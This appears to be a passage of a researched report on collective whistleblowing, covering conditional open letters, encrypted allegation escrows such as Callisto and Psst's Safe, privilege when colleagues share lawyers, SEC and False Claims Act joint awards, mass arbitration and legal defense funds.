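- Signers always pay the 0.06, but they benefit only when the letter appears. To cover the cost, the benefit has to include another 0.06/0.375 = 0.16.

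The benefit needed is 0.15 + 0.16 = 0.31. People who value speaking at between 0.31 and 0.40 would sign the conditional letter but not the open one.

The choice of threshold matters a great deal. Signing must also be worthwhile for someone who ends up in the smallest group that the holder would publish, where the exposure cost is 1 minus the threshold. The benefit needed is the larger of the two requirements. Applying Cashman's formulas to other thresholds gives these results:

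| Threshold | Chance of publication | To cover average exposure and signing | To be safe in the smallest published group | Benefit needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 50% | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 37.5% | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 0.8 | 25% | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 0.9 | 12.5% | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.53 |

A threshold of 0.6 gives no advantage over an open letter, because the smallest published group would be too exposed. A threshold of 0.9 is worse than an open letter. It protects signers very well when enough people join, but that happens so rarely that few people would bother to sign.

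Even at 0.7, the advantage disappears if the burden of signing exceeds about 0.094. It also disappears if a large group is no safer than a small one, since signers then take on an extra burden for no extra protection. If the committed group already meets the threshold, the condition protects nobody, because the letter will appear whatever the others do.

Cashman excludes from the model cases where one report is enough or where only the first person to report earns a reward, because additional participants may then discourage others from joining. The False Claims Act allows only the first person to bring a claim, so an employee with evidence of fraud may have a reason to hurry. There is usually no reward for being the first to warn about a danger that breaks no law.

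#### Who holds the list

The holder of a conditional letter has a list of dissenters that an employer would want, and the letter could even be a trap. In the worked example, each signer would bear an exposure cost of 0.8 if the holder passed the names to the employer. Cashman's formula implies that signers must be more than 96% sure that the holder is honest before the conditional letter is better for them than the open one. The condition saves each signer only 0.09, so even a small chance of betrayal cancels the gain.

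An employer could also plant signers who renounce the letter as soon as it appears. Collecting more names than safety requires helps protect against this. Suppose at least 20 signers must stay on for the group to be safe, five people are firmly committed, and up to a quarter of the others might back out. The threshold should then be 25, because even if five of the other 20 backed out, 20 signers would remain.

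In the model, undecided people sign partly because the committed group could reach the threshold without them in favorable conditions. Cashman suggests that this group could consist of people who have already spoken out or who have legal protection. Former employees might be suitable, as most of the named signers of the "Right to Warn" letter had already left their companies.

Cashman proposes collective whistleblowing as one use and cites Wells Fargo, where an independent investigation documented sales pressure, internal complaints and dismissals. Those records show that employees had reason to fear retaliation. As he acknowledges, they do not show that a larger group would have been safer, and the model depends on that. BART's dismissal of all three engineers suggests that a small group may gain very little.

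### Choosing whom to publish

People differ in how many others must sign a letter before they will sign it themselves. Cashman's companion paper, *Safe Collective Expression with Social Assurance Contracts* (2026), gives an example in which one employee has already criticized an employer's policy in public. Four others agree with the criticism, but they will sign a letter only if it carries at least two, three, five and five names respectively, counting their own.

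An open letter with one signature attracts a supporter who will sign once there are two names, counting their own, and then another who needs three. The letter stalls there because the two remaining supporters each need five names, and either one signing alone would bring the total only to four. If a holder collects both signatures privately and publishes them together, the total rises from three to five, which is enough for both. Another supporter who needs six names could then sign openly.

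To decide whose names to publish, the holder starts with everyone who has signed and removes anyone who needs a larger group. Each removal shrinks the group, so the holder repeats the check until no one left needs a larger one. This finds the largest group that meets every member's minimum. For example, if one of the two people who need five names never signs, the holder has only four names, so the holder leaves out the other person who needs five, and the public letter stays at three.

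Cashman also proves that once an open letter has stalled, no purely public method can guarantee protection to the next people who join. To guarantee it, someone has to hold signatures privately until enough people have signed. A public call for everyone to post at noon may still succeed, and it creates no list that could leak, but each person who answers it has to guess how many others will follow through.

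The proof assumes that an extra name never makes anyone less safe, but it can if an employer uses one signer to discredit the rest. Critics of the three GE engineers similarly used the foundation to which they all belonged to discredit them. Whoever holds the names also can't observe how many co-signers each person needs. Cashman suggests simple substitutes, such as requiring 500 signatures, including 100 from tenured faculty, or asking signers to state their own minimum.

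Some experimental evidence supports the idea that people think this way. Cashman describes a study by Braghieri, Bursztyn and Fasnacht in which university students voted on whether transgender women should compete in women's college sports. Attaching names to votes discouraged students from expressing controversial views, and their willingness to reveal a vote depended on how many others agreed with them. But disapproval from classmates is a milder threat than losing a job, so the experiment can't show how large a group an employee would want.

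### Splitting the secret among several holders

A holder need not be a single person or organization. Arun, Kate and colleagues (2018), in *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows*, designed a system that divides each report among several organizations, none of which can read it alone. It works in four steps:

1. Well before they have anything to report, users prove their identity to a certifying authority and register with all the holders. They receive credentials that they can each use once.
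2. To file a report, a user sends it through an anonymizing network with one of these credentials. The holders can confirm that the sender has registered but cannot tell who it is.
3. The system splits the report and the sender's identity into encrypted shares, one for each holder. A majority of holders could combine their shares to recover the information, but a minority would learn nothing.
4. The holders use a joint calculation to compare reports without reading them. When enough reports match, they recover the names and texts and send them to an authority chosen in advance.

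With five holders, an attacker who bribed or hacked two of them would learn nothing about the reports. Holders in different countries would be harder for one company or government to pressure. The system also files dummy reports at random times, so a real report filed soon after an incident does not stand out.

Each user chooses a threshold, the minimum number of matching reports, including their own, that must be released together. Suppose three people file matching reports with thresholds of 2, 3 and 5. Three reports are too few for the person who chose 5. Excluding that report leaves two, which is too few for the person who chose 3. The person who chose 2 would then be alone, so the holders release nothing. If a fourth person files a matching report with a threshold of 3, the holders can release the reports with thresholds of 2, 3 and 3, and they keep the one with a threshold of 5 sealed.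 Cashman later used the same process of elimination for letters.

Ayres and Unkovic had considered and rejected individual thresholds. They thought people would struggle to understand why a report could stay sealed after its own threshold had been met, as happens here to the person who chose 2. They also expected individual thresholds to lead to fewer investigations. Arun and colleagues thought the flexibility was worthwhile because a single corroborating witness may be enough against a classmate but not against an employer. They suggested that someone accusing an employer might want 50 others, or even 500. However, fewer than 50 people may know about a hidden technical danger.

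#### Fake reports

Anyone who can file a complaint can also file a false one to test the system. A manager who fears exposure could file a complaint against themselves, or ask a loyal employee to do it, and see whether the escrow releases anything. Arun and colleagues consider every allegation escrow vulnerable to this kind of probing.

Their remedy is to make fake reporters accountable by tying every report to a real identity, which goes to the authority with the others when a match occurs. Someone filing a fake report might try to avoid this by choosing a threshold so high that the report would never be released. The matching method is therefore designed so that a fake report can help find only genuine reports that would be released at the same time.

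The deterrent works only on people who fear the law or public embarrassment. An employee who probes the system for a manager could claim to have had a sincere concern, which would be hard to disprove. By then the authority would also have the genuine reporters' names, even though they had agreed to be identified only once enough genuine reporters had joined. A higher threshold reduces this risk, since the employer would need several fake reporters to expose one genuine one, but it also leaves more genuine reports without a match.

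### Callisto's record

Callisto, a nonprofit for survivors of sexual assault, used this approach on university campuses. Its early product let students save an account of an assault and have it sent to their school only if another student named the same person. Arun and colleagues reported that 13 universities with more than 100,000 students in total used it. Survivors who visited their university's Callisto site were five times as likely to report an assault as those who did not, and the average time before reporting fell from 11 months to four. Callisto's *Revolutionizing Support for Survivors of Sexual Assault* gives a figure of six times for people who used the product.

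These numbers may overstate the site's effect, because people who look for a reporting site are probably more willing to report in the first place. The comparisons also combine everything the site offered, including an easier way to make an ordinary report, so they can't isolate the effect of waiting for a match.

Callisto now runs a different service, Callisto Vault. Users identify the perpetrator by phone number, email address or social media account, and Callisto assigns a counselor when entries match. The perpetrator learns of the match only if survivors decide to take action and mention it. Callisto has moved away from the automatic release that Ayres and Unkovic favored and now lets survivors decide what to do after a match. Arrieta and Crivellini Eger (2026), in *Callisto*, see this as a new way to organize under threat and attribute underreporting to a system biased against survivors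 rather than to a lack of courage.

According to Callisto's *Our Impact*, the service expanded to every US college in fall 2023. Since then, survivors in 49 states have created accounts, and some matches have involved three or more people who named the same perpetrator. By April 2025 there were accounts at 477 campuses, according to Callisto's *YOU did this! SAAM 2025 Recap* (2025). At West Virginia University, faculty and staff can use the service as well as students, according to WVU's *Callisto*. Testing the prediction that most deposits go unmatched would require knowing how many deposits have been made and how many remain sealed.

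Matching reports would be harder in an escrow for technical dangers than in Callisto, where two survivors who enter the same phone number are almost certainly talking about the same person. Engineers may describe one flaw in different words, or see different symptoms of it, and their reports will match only if somebody recognizes the connection.

### Psst's Safe

Psst, a nonprofit founded in September 2024, runs an escrow for technology and government employees called the Safe. The Safe opened in January 2025, according to TIME. Psst's co-founder, the whistleblower lawyer Jennifer Gibson, said in GIJN's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers* that it was loosely modeled on Callisto Vault.

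Psst lets depositors ask to speak to a lawyer immediately, keep the deposit sealed unless it matches another, or save a private, dated record for later. Psst added the last option after the others, and it could help someone who is not yet sure that a problem is serious.

Psst's lawyers match reports by hand. Psst encrypts the reports but leaves the company name and area of work readable to its legal team. When these details suggest a match, a lawyer decrypts the reports, checks whether they concern the same thing, and contacts each depositor separately. Depositors do not learn each other's identities unless they later choose to work together. They can remain anonymous to the lawyers as long as they provide a way to be reached. Unlike the escrow that Ayres and Unkovic proposed, Psst first gives matched depositors legal advice, and none of them has to go any further.

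In its first year, Psst received about 100 requests for support, including deposits from 55 employees. Gibson told GIJN that the Safe had matched at least one employee's concerns with a colleague's, but that most people wanted to speak to a lawyer right away. She hoped for a couple of hundred requests by the end of the second year and more use of matching. These appear to be the latest public figures.

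So far, the Safe has been more useful as a way to reach a lawyer than as an escrow. One of its depositors was Attaullah Baig, WhatsApp's former head of security, who sued Meta, alleging that it ignored major security flaws. Psst advised him and helped him find an employment lawyer at no cost to him. Gibson thinks too few people know about matching. People worried enough to contact Psst may also not want to wait for a colleague who might never appear.

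The small number of matches is not surprising, since the 55 depositors come from many companies and government agencies. Results from other kinds of escrow have varied widely with how likely deposits were to match. Ayres and Unkovic describe a dating escrow at Yale in 2004, in which 773 people on one campus entered 5,143 names and the system found 856 matches, and a Nebraska escrow for lawsuit settlement offers, which received 252 offers and settled one case. They recommended introducing allegation escrows at well-known universities first, because users in a closed community could be fairly sure that other victims had heard of the service. For Psst, the equivalent would be to recruit heavily at a few companies before expanding to others.

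#### The Harvard tools

Manual matching requires depositors to trust Psst's lawyers. *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* (Jones, 2025) reports that in August 2025 Psst had five employees and was developing an algorithm to replace manual matching. Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab worked with Psst on how depositors could prove where they work without giving their names, and how reports could stay unreadable until they matched.

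Nora Trapp, an engineer at the lab, describes three prototypes for proving employment:

- Employees connect from the office network through a disguised route that looks like a visit to an ordinary website. The server recognizes the company's internet address and issues a signed token.
- A browser extension proves that a site such as LinkedIn has verified the person's work email, while hiding their name and full address. This can work for former employees too.
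- The tool makes up a random grocery list, which employees email from their work account to their personal one. The company's mail server automatically signs outgoing messages, and this signature proves that the list came from a company account.

Each method has weaknesses. Small companies often don't have their own block of internet addresses, and visitors may be able to use an office network. Connecting from the office also conflicts with Psst's advice that people leave the site at once if they are using an employer's device or network. Even a confirmed employee may not know about the danger, so the lawyers or journalists who receive a report would still have to check it.

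The lab's Rendezvous Protocol handles the matching. It encrypts a report on the employee's device so that only a chosen recipient, such as Psst, can read it. It then splits the encrypted report into fragments and stores them on independent servers. The employee labels the report with a company and a type of concern, such as "fraud" or "AI safety". Once enough reports have the same labels, the servers send their fragments to the recipient, who reassembles and decrypts the reports.

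The protocol differs from the design by Arun and colleagues in two ways that matter to users. The recipient sets one threshold for everyone, so an employee can't choose a higher one. But if the server operators conspired to combine their fragments early, they would still have only an encrypted report and would need the recipient's key to read it. Trapp describes a working prototype, and the lab has published its code.

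Automatic matching depends heavily on the labels. If "AI safety" covers everything from a faulty test to a security breach, two unrelated complaints could trigger a release, and neither employee would have a witness. More specific labels would reduce false matches but miss real ones. At BART, Bruder worked in a different department from the other two engineers, so an escrow that matched reports by department might not have matched his report with theirs. A lawyer who reads the reports can catch these mistakes, but only by seeing information that the automated system would keep hidden.

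### Small teams, subpoenas and NDAs

Escrows work worst when very few people know about a danger. Suppose each person who knows has a 20% chance of making a deposit, independently of the others. An escrow with a threshold of two deposits then has a 62% chance of reaching it if ten people know, but only a 10% chance if three know. With a threshold of three, the chances fall to 32% and less than 1%.

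Members of a small team also have little anonymity after a release. If only four people saw a test result, an accurate description of it narrows the source to those four, even without names. Information about the escrow can expose people before any release. Ayres and Unkovic wanted to publish the number of deposits to encourage others, but warned that if a new deposit appeared at a small law school soon after an incident, a professor could infer that somebody had complained. Cashman similarly distinguishes keeping the names secret after a failed attempt from keeping the attempt secret. In a team of four, keeping the names secret gives little protection if the attempt is known.

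TIME pointed out that an opponent could also sue to obtain the key that decrypts deposits, which a Psst lawyer can access. Psst has promised not to hand over deposits willingly and to fight any attempt to force it. It relies on attorney-client privilege, which keeps requests for legal advice confidential. Depositors who ask for contact, either now or after a match, therefore confirm that they want legal advice. Those who only save a private record do not confirm this, so their claim to privilege may be weaker. The company names and work areas that Psst leaves unencrypted could be easier to obtain than the reports.

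Splitting a report among several organizations makes a subpoena less useful, because no single organization can hand over a readable copy. A court might still order enough of them to cooperate, especially if they were all in one country. It could also order employees to produce their own notes and messages, which no escrow can protect.

Giving confidential information to an escrow may also breach an employee's NDA, even if nobody reads it. Encryption makes harm to the company less likely, but the contract may forbid the transfer itself. The federal trade-secret immunity is limited to suspected violations of law. It might cover a deposit with Psst's lawyers about fraud, but probably not a report about a danger that breaks no law, or one stored on servers run by people who are not lawyers. Psst's public FAQ does not address whether a deposit breaches an NDA.

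Employees can lower the risk by depositing less. A first deposit might name only the company and the area of work and describe the concern in general terms, while the employee leaves the documents where they are until a lawyer has given advice. But vague deposits are harder to match. A conditional letter can leave out confidential facts, since the holder needs only a signature to an agreed text. Its signers could still breach a non-disparagement clause, and the public would learn little more from it than from "Right to Warn".

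## Sharing lawyers and combining claims

A court can order employees to hand over the notes and messages in which they planned a disclosure. Bringing in a lawyer early keeps some of that planning confidential. Group members can share one lawyer, or each can hire their own and let the lawyers work together.

Sharing a lawyer also saves money, although not much compared with what an insider stands to lose. If advising one employee costs $20,000 and each further client adds $4,000, ten colleagues would pay $5,600 each. In the earlier example, that reduces the expected cost of $632,500 by about $14,000. Members benefit more from learning which disclosures the law protects before any of them makes one.

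### What privilege covers

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. It usually covers a first consultation, even if the person never hires the lawyer. AIWI notes that a lawyer can also bring in a technical expert under the privilege, which would help an engineer who is unsure how serious a flaw is.

Messages between colleagues are generally not privileged, because nobody in the conversation is a lawyer giving advice. A court can order the members of a group chat to produce it even if it is encrypted. Copying in a lawyer or typing "privileged" at the top doesn't make a message privileged if it wasn't a request for legal advice.

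The privilege protects what a client told the lawyer, but not the underlying facts, as the US Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). An engineer who has told a lawyer about a failed test must still answer truthfully if asked under oath whether it failed. Because of *Upjohn*, company lawyers often begin interviews by warning employees that the lawyers represent the company. The company owns the privilege over these interviews and can share what the employee says with anyone.

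Employees can lose attorney-client privilege by using their employer's equipment to write to a lawyer. In *Holmes v. Petrovich Development* (2011), a California appeals court held that an employee's emails to her own lawyer were not privileged because she had sent them from a work computer. The company had warned staff that it might monitor their messages.

### One lawyer for the group

When colleagues share a lawyer, they should assume that whatever one of them tells the lawyer about the matter will reach the others. If a client insists on keeping something important from the rest, the lawyer usually has to withdraw.

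The employer can't see these communications unless the clients waive the privilege. A federal appeals court set out the usual rule for waiver in *In re Teleglobe Communications* (2007). A client may reveal communications with the lawyer that concern only that client, but revealing the group's joint communications requires every client's consent. If the clients later sue each other, none of them can use the privilege against the rest.

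The American Bar Association publishes model rules of conduct that most states have adopted with changes. Under these rules, a lawyer may represent people whose interests conflict only if the lawyer reasonably believes each will get competent representation and each agrees in writing. Conflicts are common among insiders. A current employee may want to keep their job, while a former one wants to talk to the press. A third may have approved the safety test that the others criticize, and might do best by seeking immunity and testifying about the other two.

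Each client decides whether to settle, so an employer can try to split the group by offering one member a generous deal in return for cooperation. The lawyer then has a client whose testimony may hurt the others, and can't challenge that testimony without using what that client said in confidence. Usually the lawyer has to withdraw from the whole matter, and the remaining clients must pay someone new to learn the case. Clients can agree at the start that the lawyer may keep representing the others if one leaves, but a court may refuse to enforce that agreement.

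Suppose an employer jointly offers three colleagues who share a lawyer $900,000 to drop all their claims. The lawyer has to tell each of them about everyone's claims and everyone's share, and each must consent in a signed document. Two of them can't outvote the third, even if all three agreed beforehand to follow the majority. This protects a member with a strong claim from being forced to accept a low group offer, but it also lets one member block a settlement the others badly need. The BART engineers accepted their settlement partly because they had run short of money.

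The model rules don't allow a settlement to forbid the lawyer from representing other employees, so the company can't use a deal with the first client to deprive later ones of the lawyer who knows the case best.

### Separate lawyers who cooperate

Colleagues whose interests differ can hire separate lawyers and sign a common-interest agreement. A client who shows legal advice to an outsider normally loses attorney-client privilege over it. The agreement records that the clients share a legal interest, so that their lawyers can exchange research, drafts and accounts of what each client saw without losing the privilege.

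Each lawyer is loyal to one client, and each client chooses what to share. A member can waive confidentiality for their own contributions but not for anyone else's. Under *Teleglobe*, the lawyers must share the material themselves, so clients who forward it to one another may lose the protection.

A signed agreement does not create the privilege if the law would not otherwise recognize it. The members must share a legal interest, and wanting the company to behave better is not enough. The privilege would probably cover a discussion of how to answer a threatened lawsuit, but probably not one about which newspaper to call. California courts also ask whether sharing the information was reasonably necessary for the purpose for which the client consulted the lawyer. New York's highest court limits the protection to matters involving pending or reasonably anticipated litigation. Employees who are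 still deciding whether to speak out may not meet that test.

Separate lawyers are most useful when a member settles or starts helping the employer, because the others keep their lawyers when that member leaves the arrangement. The agreement normally requires the departing member to give notice and return what the others shared. That member can testify about the facts but may not reveal the group's legal advice.

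Members who change sides may lose protection for their own earlier statements. In *United States v. Almeida* (2003), a defendant spoke in confidence to a co-defendant's lawyer and later testified for the government. A federal appeals court held that the lawyer could use those statements to cross-examine him. *Almeida* was a criminal case, but many common-interest agreements include a similar term.

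This arrangement costs more, since every member needs their own lawyer. A group could compromise by sharing one lawyer among members in the same position and hiring another for the manager who signed off on the test.

### Where the government pays for information

Few employees could afford years of legal work at an hourly rate. In finance they often don't have to, because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, pays for useful tips. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), if original information leads to an enforcement action with sanctions above $1 million, the SEC pays 10% to 30% of the money it collects. It presumes an award of the full 30% if that comes to $5 million or less and nothing counts against the whistleblower, such as reporting unreasonably late or taking part in the misconduct.

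A whistleblower can file anonymously with the SEC through a lawyer, but must reveal their name to the agency before it pays them an award. A separate SEC rule bars employers from using NDAs to impede these reports.

Lawyers take such cases for a contingency fee, which the client owes only if there is an award. The fee is often 30% to 40% of the award. AIWI puts it at 15% to 30% of the government's recovery, but the False Claims Act sets that range for the whistleblower's own share, and the lawyer's fee normally comes out of that share.

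The program's payments more than doubled last year. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) reports more than $158 million in 65 awards for the year that ended in September, up from about $60 million in 48 awards the year before. Most claims still fail. In fiscal 2025 the SEC denied awards to 275 people, nearly six for every person it paid. It received about 27,000 tips that year, though two people sent around 12,000 of them.

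Future awards depend on what the SEC recovers now. The SEC (2026) obtained orders for $1.095 billion in fiscal 2026, down from $8.2 billion in fiscal 2024, when more than half the total came from a single judgment. A lawyer choosing cases today would have reason to be more selective.

#### Joint claims

US law defines an SEC whistleblower as one person or "2 or more individuals acting jointly". Colleagues can therefore file as a team and receive one award.

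The SEC's *Order Determining Whistleblower Award Claims* (2025) shows why employees might want to combine their claims. The head of a firm had restricted its financial information so that no one else could see all of it. Two employees combined what they knew and showed that the firm had misrepresented one of its main investment projects. They filed through the same lawyer and received more than $4.5 million. The SEC splits a joint award equally unless the claimants jointly request a different division in writing within ten days of the order.

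Teammates who disagree about how to divide an award may have to accept equal shares. *Johnston v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (Ginsburg, 2022) describes a team of financial advisers at Citigroup who told the SEC that the company had misrepresented its tests of certain funds. The SEC split about $27 million equally between two of them, Michael Johnston and Michael Mittman. Johnston said he alone had discovered the problem and that an oral agreement entitled him to about 90%, or around $24 million instead of $13.5 million.

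Johnston lost in a federal appeals court. The SEC had relied on the fact that the two men attended a meeting as one team with one lawyer, and that nobody had told the agency who contributed what. The court agreed that Mittman qualified because he had helped provide the information, whether or not he had helped discover it. It had no power to review the division of the money. By then the two had fallen out and Mittman had applied separately. Investment Executive's *Prospect of whistleblower riches causes friction* covered the dispute when the SEC announced the award.

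Under the ruling, a colleague who mainly corroborates someone else's discovery can still earn a share of an award, which gives potential witnesses a reason to join a group. Before they file, members should put in writing how they will divide any award, because the SEC ignored Johnston's oral agreement.

One member's mistake can also hurt the others. In July 2026 the SEC paid two pairs of whistleblowers in the same case. According to the SEC's *Order Determining Whistleblower Award Claims* (2026), one person in each pair had waited unreasonably long to report, so both pairs lost the presumption of a maximum award. People who leave a report in escrow until a colleague files a matching one might also be accused of unreasonable delay.

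#### Going to the press first

A group that wants both publicity and an award has to be careful about the order in which it goes to the press and to the regulator. *Doe v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (Rogers, 2026) describes an insider whose disclosures to the press led the SEC to open a successful case. Congressional investigators contacted him within days, and the SEC contacted him in the following months. He filed the official form more than eleven months after the SEC's first contact, and the SEC refused him an award because he had not come forward "voluntarily", meaning before officials asked.

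The appeals court upheld that rule but told the SEC to reconsider his request for an exemption, because the agency had barely explained its refusal. Insiders can avoid the problem by filing with the SEC before they speak to a reporter or at the same time. Under the rule, an official inquiry sent to a person's lawyer also counts as an inquiry to that person. If colleagues share a lawyer and only one has filed, an inquiry to that lawyer could disqualify the others.

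### The False Claims Act rewards speed

The False Claims Act handles multiple insiders differently. Each lawsuit starts under seal, and the Justice Department decides whether to take it over. The insider normally receives 15% to 25% of the recovery if the department takes over and 25% to 30% if it does not. A losing defendant also pays the insider's reasonable legal fees.

While the first suit is pending, no other private person may bring a related one based on the same underlying facts. A second insider with better evidence can therefore end up with nothing, and may not even know about the first suit because it is sealed. Anyone who spends six months persuading colleagues to join a suit risks one of them filing alone first.

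Several insiders can file one complaint together, but they should do so from the start, because courts have disagreed about whether the first-to-file rule blocks someone who joins a pending suit.

At the SEC, by contrast, a later tip can earn more than the first. In the July 2026 case, the first pair prompted the SEC to open its investigation and received about $200,000. The second pair contributed to the open investigation and received about $1.2 million because their information was more extensive. But early tips often earn more. Investment Executive reported a case in which the SEC paid $9 million to the person whose tip opened the investigation and $3 million to another who claimed to be the original source of that tip. Someone who confides in a colleague without agreeing to file together may receive the smaller award.

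### Three colleagues, filing together or separately

Suppose three colleagues each hold part of the evidence of a fraud, and the government collects $10 million. The SEC pays the maximum 30%, or $3 million, and a lawyer takes one third of that. Filing separately would not raise the total because, as the SEC noted in another order, awards to all whistleblowers in a case can't exceed 30% of the money collected.

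Whistleblowers who file together receive equal shares. Three joint whistleblowers divided $12 million this way in 2024 (Willkie, *SEC grants three joint whistleblowers a $12 million award*, 2024). When whistleblowers file separately, the SEC weighs each person's contribution. In one such case, three people received $110,000, $190,000 and $270,000 (Outten & Golden, *SEC Grants Awards to Multiple Whistleblowers for Critical Information*, 2026). The second row of the table uses those proportions.

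The last two rows apply to fraud against the government and use an assumed False Claims Act share of 20%. They exclude any legal fees the defendant pays.

| How they file | Largest contributor | Middle contributor | Smallest contributor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEC, together | $667,000 | $667,000 | $667,000 |
| SEC, separately | $947,000 | $667,000 | $386,000 |
| False Claims Act, together | $444,000 | $444,000 | $444,000 |
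| False Claims Act, largest contributor files first | $1,333,000 | $0 | $0 |

If the SEC were certain to win, the largest contributor would rather file separately. But a joint tip may be more likely to succeed, since investigators get all the evidence at once. The largest contributor does better by filing jointly if that makes success at least 1.42 times as likely ($947,000 divided by $667,000). If separate tips had a 10% chance, a joint tip would need just over 14%. The two employees at the secretive firm could probably have easily exceeded that ratio, because neither could see enough alone. The group can also agree to give the largest contributor more than a third.

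Under the False Claims Act, for filing together to be worthwhile, the largest contributor would need it to triple the chance of success, or would need a larger share of the award. A colleague could also file first, which would leave the largest contributor with nothing.

### Whether payment brings information out

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Among frauds that the companies did not reveal themselves, employees exposed 17%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills and insiders can often use the False Claims Act, employees exposed 41%, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so the Act's financial rewards for whistleblowers may not explain the whole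 gap.

In the same work, 82% of the cases in which the employee's name was known involved a claim that exposure had led to the person losing their job, quitting under pressure or having their duties changed significantly.

Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos came closer to isolating the effect of money by using appeals-court rulings that changed the financial incentives under the False Claims Act in some parts of the country but not others. Where the incentives grew, insiders filed more lawsuits. The Justice Department also investigated for longer and joined a larger share of the suits, and more of them ended in settlements. If the money had mainly attracted weak claims, the government would probably have joined a smaller share.

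*Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (2018), by Andrew Call and colleagues, compared enforcement actions with and without a whistleblower. Those with a whistleblower had penalties against the company about $93 million higher and prison sentences for executives about 27 months longer. Regulators also began proceedings sooner in these cases. Serious frauds may attract more whistleblowers, which may explain some of these differences.

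More recently, Philip Berger and Heemin Lee studied whether the law that created the SEC program deterred accounting fraud, in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022). Some companies already faced similar state laws because state pension funds owned their shares, so the new program changed less for them. Compared with those companies, the likelihood of accounting fraud fell by 12% to 22% at companies newly exposed to such a law.

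These findings are good evidence that paying for information works, but much weaker evidence on whether it works better for groups, because none of the four compares joint whistleblowers with lone ones.

### Dangers that bring in no money

Contingency fees rarely help someone who warns that a lawful product is dangerous, because there is usually no recovery for the lawyer to share. A company that misleads investors about a danger may violate securities law, but that case is about the deception. The size of the recovery depends on the sanctions, which may have little to do with how dangerous the product is.

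An employee who suffers retaliation may still find a lawyer who will work on contingency, because lost pay and equity can support a claim for damages. But that help comes after the harm, and only if some law forbids the retaliation. Before the disclosure, when good advice could prevent the most damage, the employee has to pay for a lawyer or find a nonprofit that will.

Legislators can extend rewards to warnings about physical dangers if they also give a regulator the power to impose fines. US law offers people who report certain safety violations by carmakers 10% to 30% of the resulting sanctions. In 2021 the road-safety regulator paid more than $24 million to Kim Gwang-ho, a former Hyundai engineer who had reported that the company was too slow to recall cars with faulty engines. Although he was warning about a safety problem, his award still depended on a legal violation and a penalty.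 No US program appears to offer similar rewards for warnings about AI models.

### Mass arbitration

Employees can also combine claims against their employer. Many companies require staff to settle disputes in arbitration and forbid them to join class actions, so each person has to bring a claim alone. In a mass arbitration, a law firm files hundreds or thousands of these individual claims together. The employer usually pays most of the arbitration fees, including one for each claim, and can owe millions before an arbitrator hears any evidence.

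In 2018, 12,501 Uber drivers filed arbitration claims that the company had wrongly classified them as contractors instead of employees. At $1,500 each, the filing fees came to almost $19 million. By November Uber had paid them in only 296 cases, and drivers asked a federal court to make the company follow its arbitration agreement. The number of drivers with claims eventually passed 60,000. In 2019, as it prepared to go public, Uber disclosed that it would pay $146 million to $170 million to settle with most of them, or roughly $3,000 per driver, including lawyers' fees.

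The drivers had leverage because there were so many of them, and a research laboratory has far fewer employees. Filing fees for 100 researchers at Uber's rate would total $150,000, a small sum for a frontier AI company. In 2024 the American Arbitration Association also introduced a flat opening fee for large groups of similar claims, so companies no longer face the full bill at the start.

A smaller group could still exert pressure if each claim were large. If a company canceled the vested equity of 50 former employees under the same clause and each lost $1 million, the company would face $50 million in claims and might lose many of them for the same reason. But the employees might have to share the costs. OpenAI's 2024 exit terms made each side pay half, although California courts may refuse to enforce such a split when an employee's claim rests on rights that people cannot legally sign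 away.

Arbitration is usually private, so the public may learn nothing about a danger even from a successful mass filing. In California, however, an employer that willfully fails to pay its arbitration fees within 30 days of the due date can lose the right to arbitrate, and the employee can then take the claim to open court.

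## Legal defense funds, mutual aid and indemnities

An employee whose warning will bring no award or damages can't pay a lawyer with a share of the proceeds, so someone else has to cover the fees. Legal defense funds usually raise money from foundations and individual donors, while mutual-aid funds usually raise it from other workers. Union dues finance strike and litigation funds. An indemnity can come from a single backer, as when CBS indemnified a tobacco insider in the 1990s.

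Legal defense funds, mutual aid and indemnities can all help a person who speaks out alone, unlike a joint disclosure. But the money makes speaking out easier only if the employee can count on it beforehand, and most funds choose cases individually and promise nothing in advance.

### A large fund with published rules

The TIME'S UP Legal Defense Fund pays for cases about sexual harassment at work, so it wouldn't help an engineer who raises a safety concern. It is still a useful example of a large fund because its administrator has published its rules and many of its results. The fund opened in January 2018. By November 2019 it had raised more than $24 million and committed over $10 million to 174 cases, according to the National Women's Law Center (2019). The commitments averaged about $57,000 per case.

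Only lawyers can apply. Under the rules in the National Women's Law Center's *Attorney Application for Financial Support* (2020), they have to show that the client would struggle to find adequate representation without the money, or that paying for it would cause serious hardship. The case must also meet at least one priority, such as harassment of several people at one company or retaliation as extreme as a lawsuit. The fund pays a discounted hourly rate up to a limit, which it can exceed in exceptional cases:

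| Work | Hourly rate | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investigating a claim | $200 | $3,000 |
| Negotiating or filing with an agency | $200 | $10,000 |
| Litigating in a trial court | $200 | $100,000 |
| Appealing | $200 | $50,000 |
| Defending a client against a lawsuit or threat | $300 | $250,000 |

A lawyer pursuing a claim has to apply to the fund again at each stage, so a client may reach the end of negotiations without knowing whether the fund will pay for a lawsuit. A lawyer defending a client doesn't have to reapply, because the client didn't choose the dispute, and can receive more money, because a defendant who wins usually can't recover legal fees. The fund tries to keep purely defensive cases to 30% of what it awards. A fund for AI employees might need to spend a larger share on defense, since their main legal risk is being sued over confidential information.

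The fund can pay some costs in advance. It can also cover a retainer, the deposit a lawyer asks for at the start, according to the National Women's Law Center's *Attorney FAQs* (2020). But it never repays clients for money they have already spent, including savings an employee used to pay a lawyer before seeking the fund's help.

The center's staff choose cases without influence from donors, who also have no control over legal strategy. This protects a client who wants a quiet settlement when a donor would prefer a public trial.

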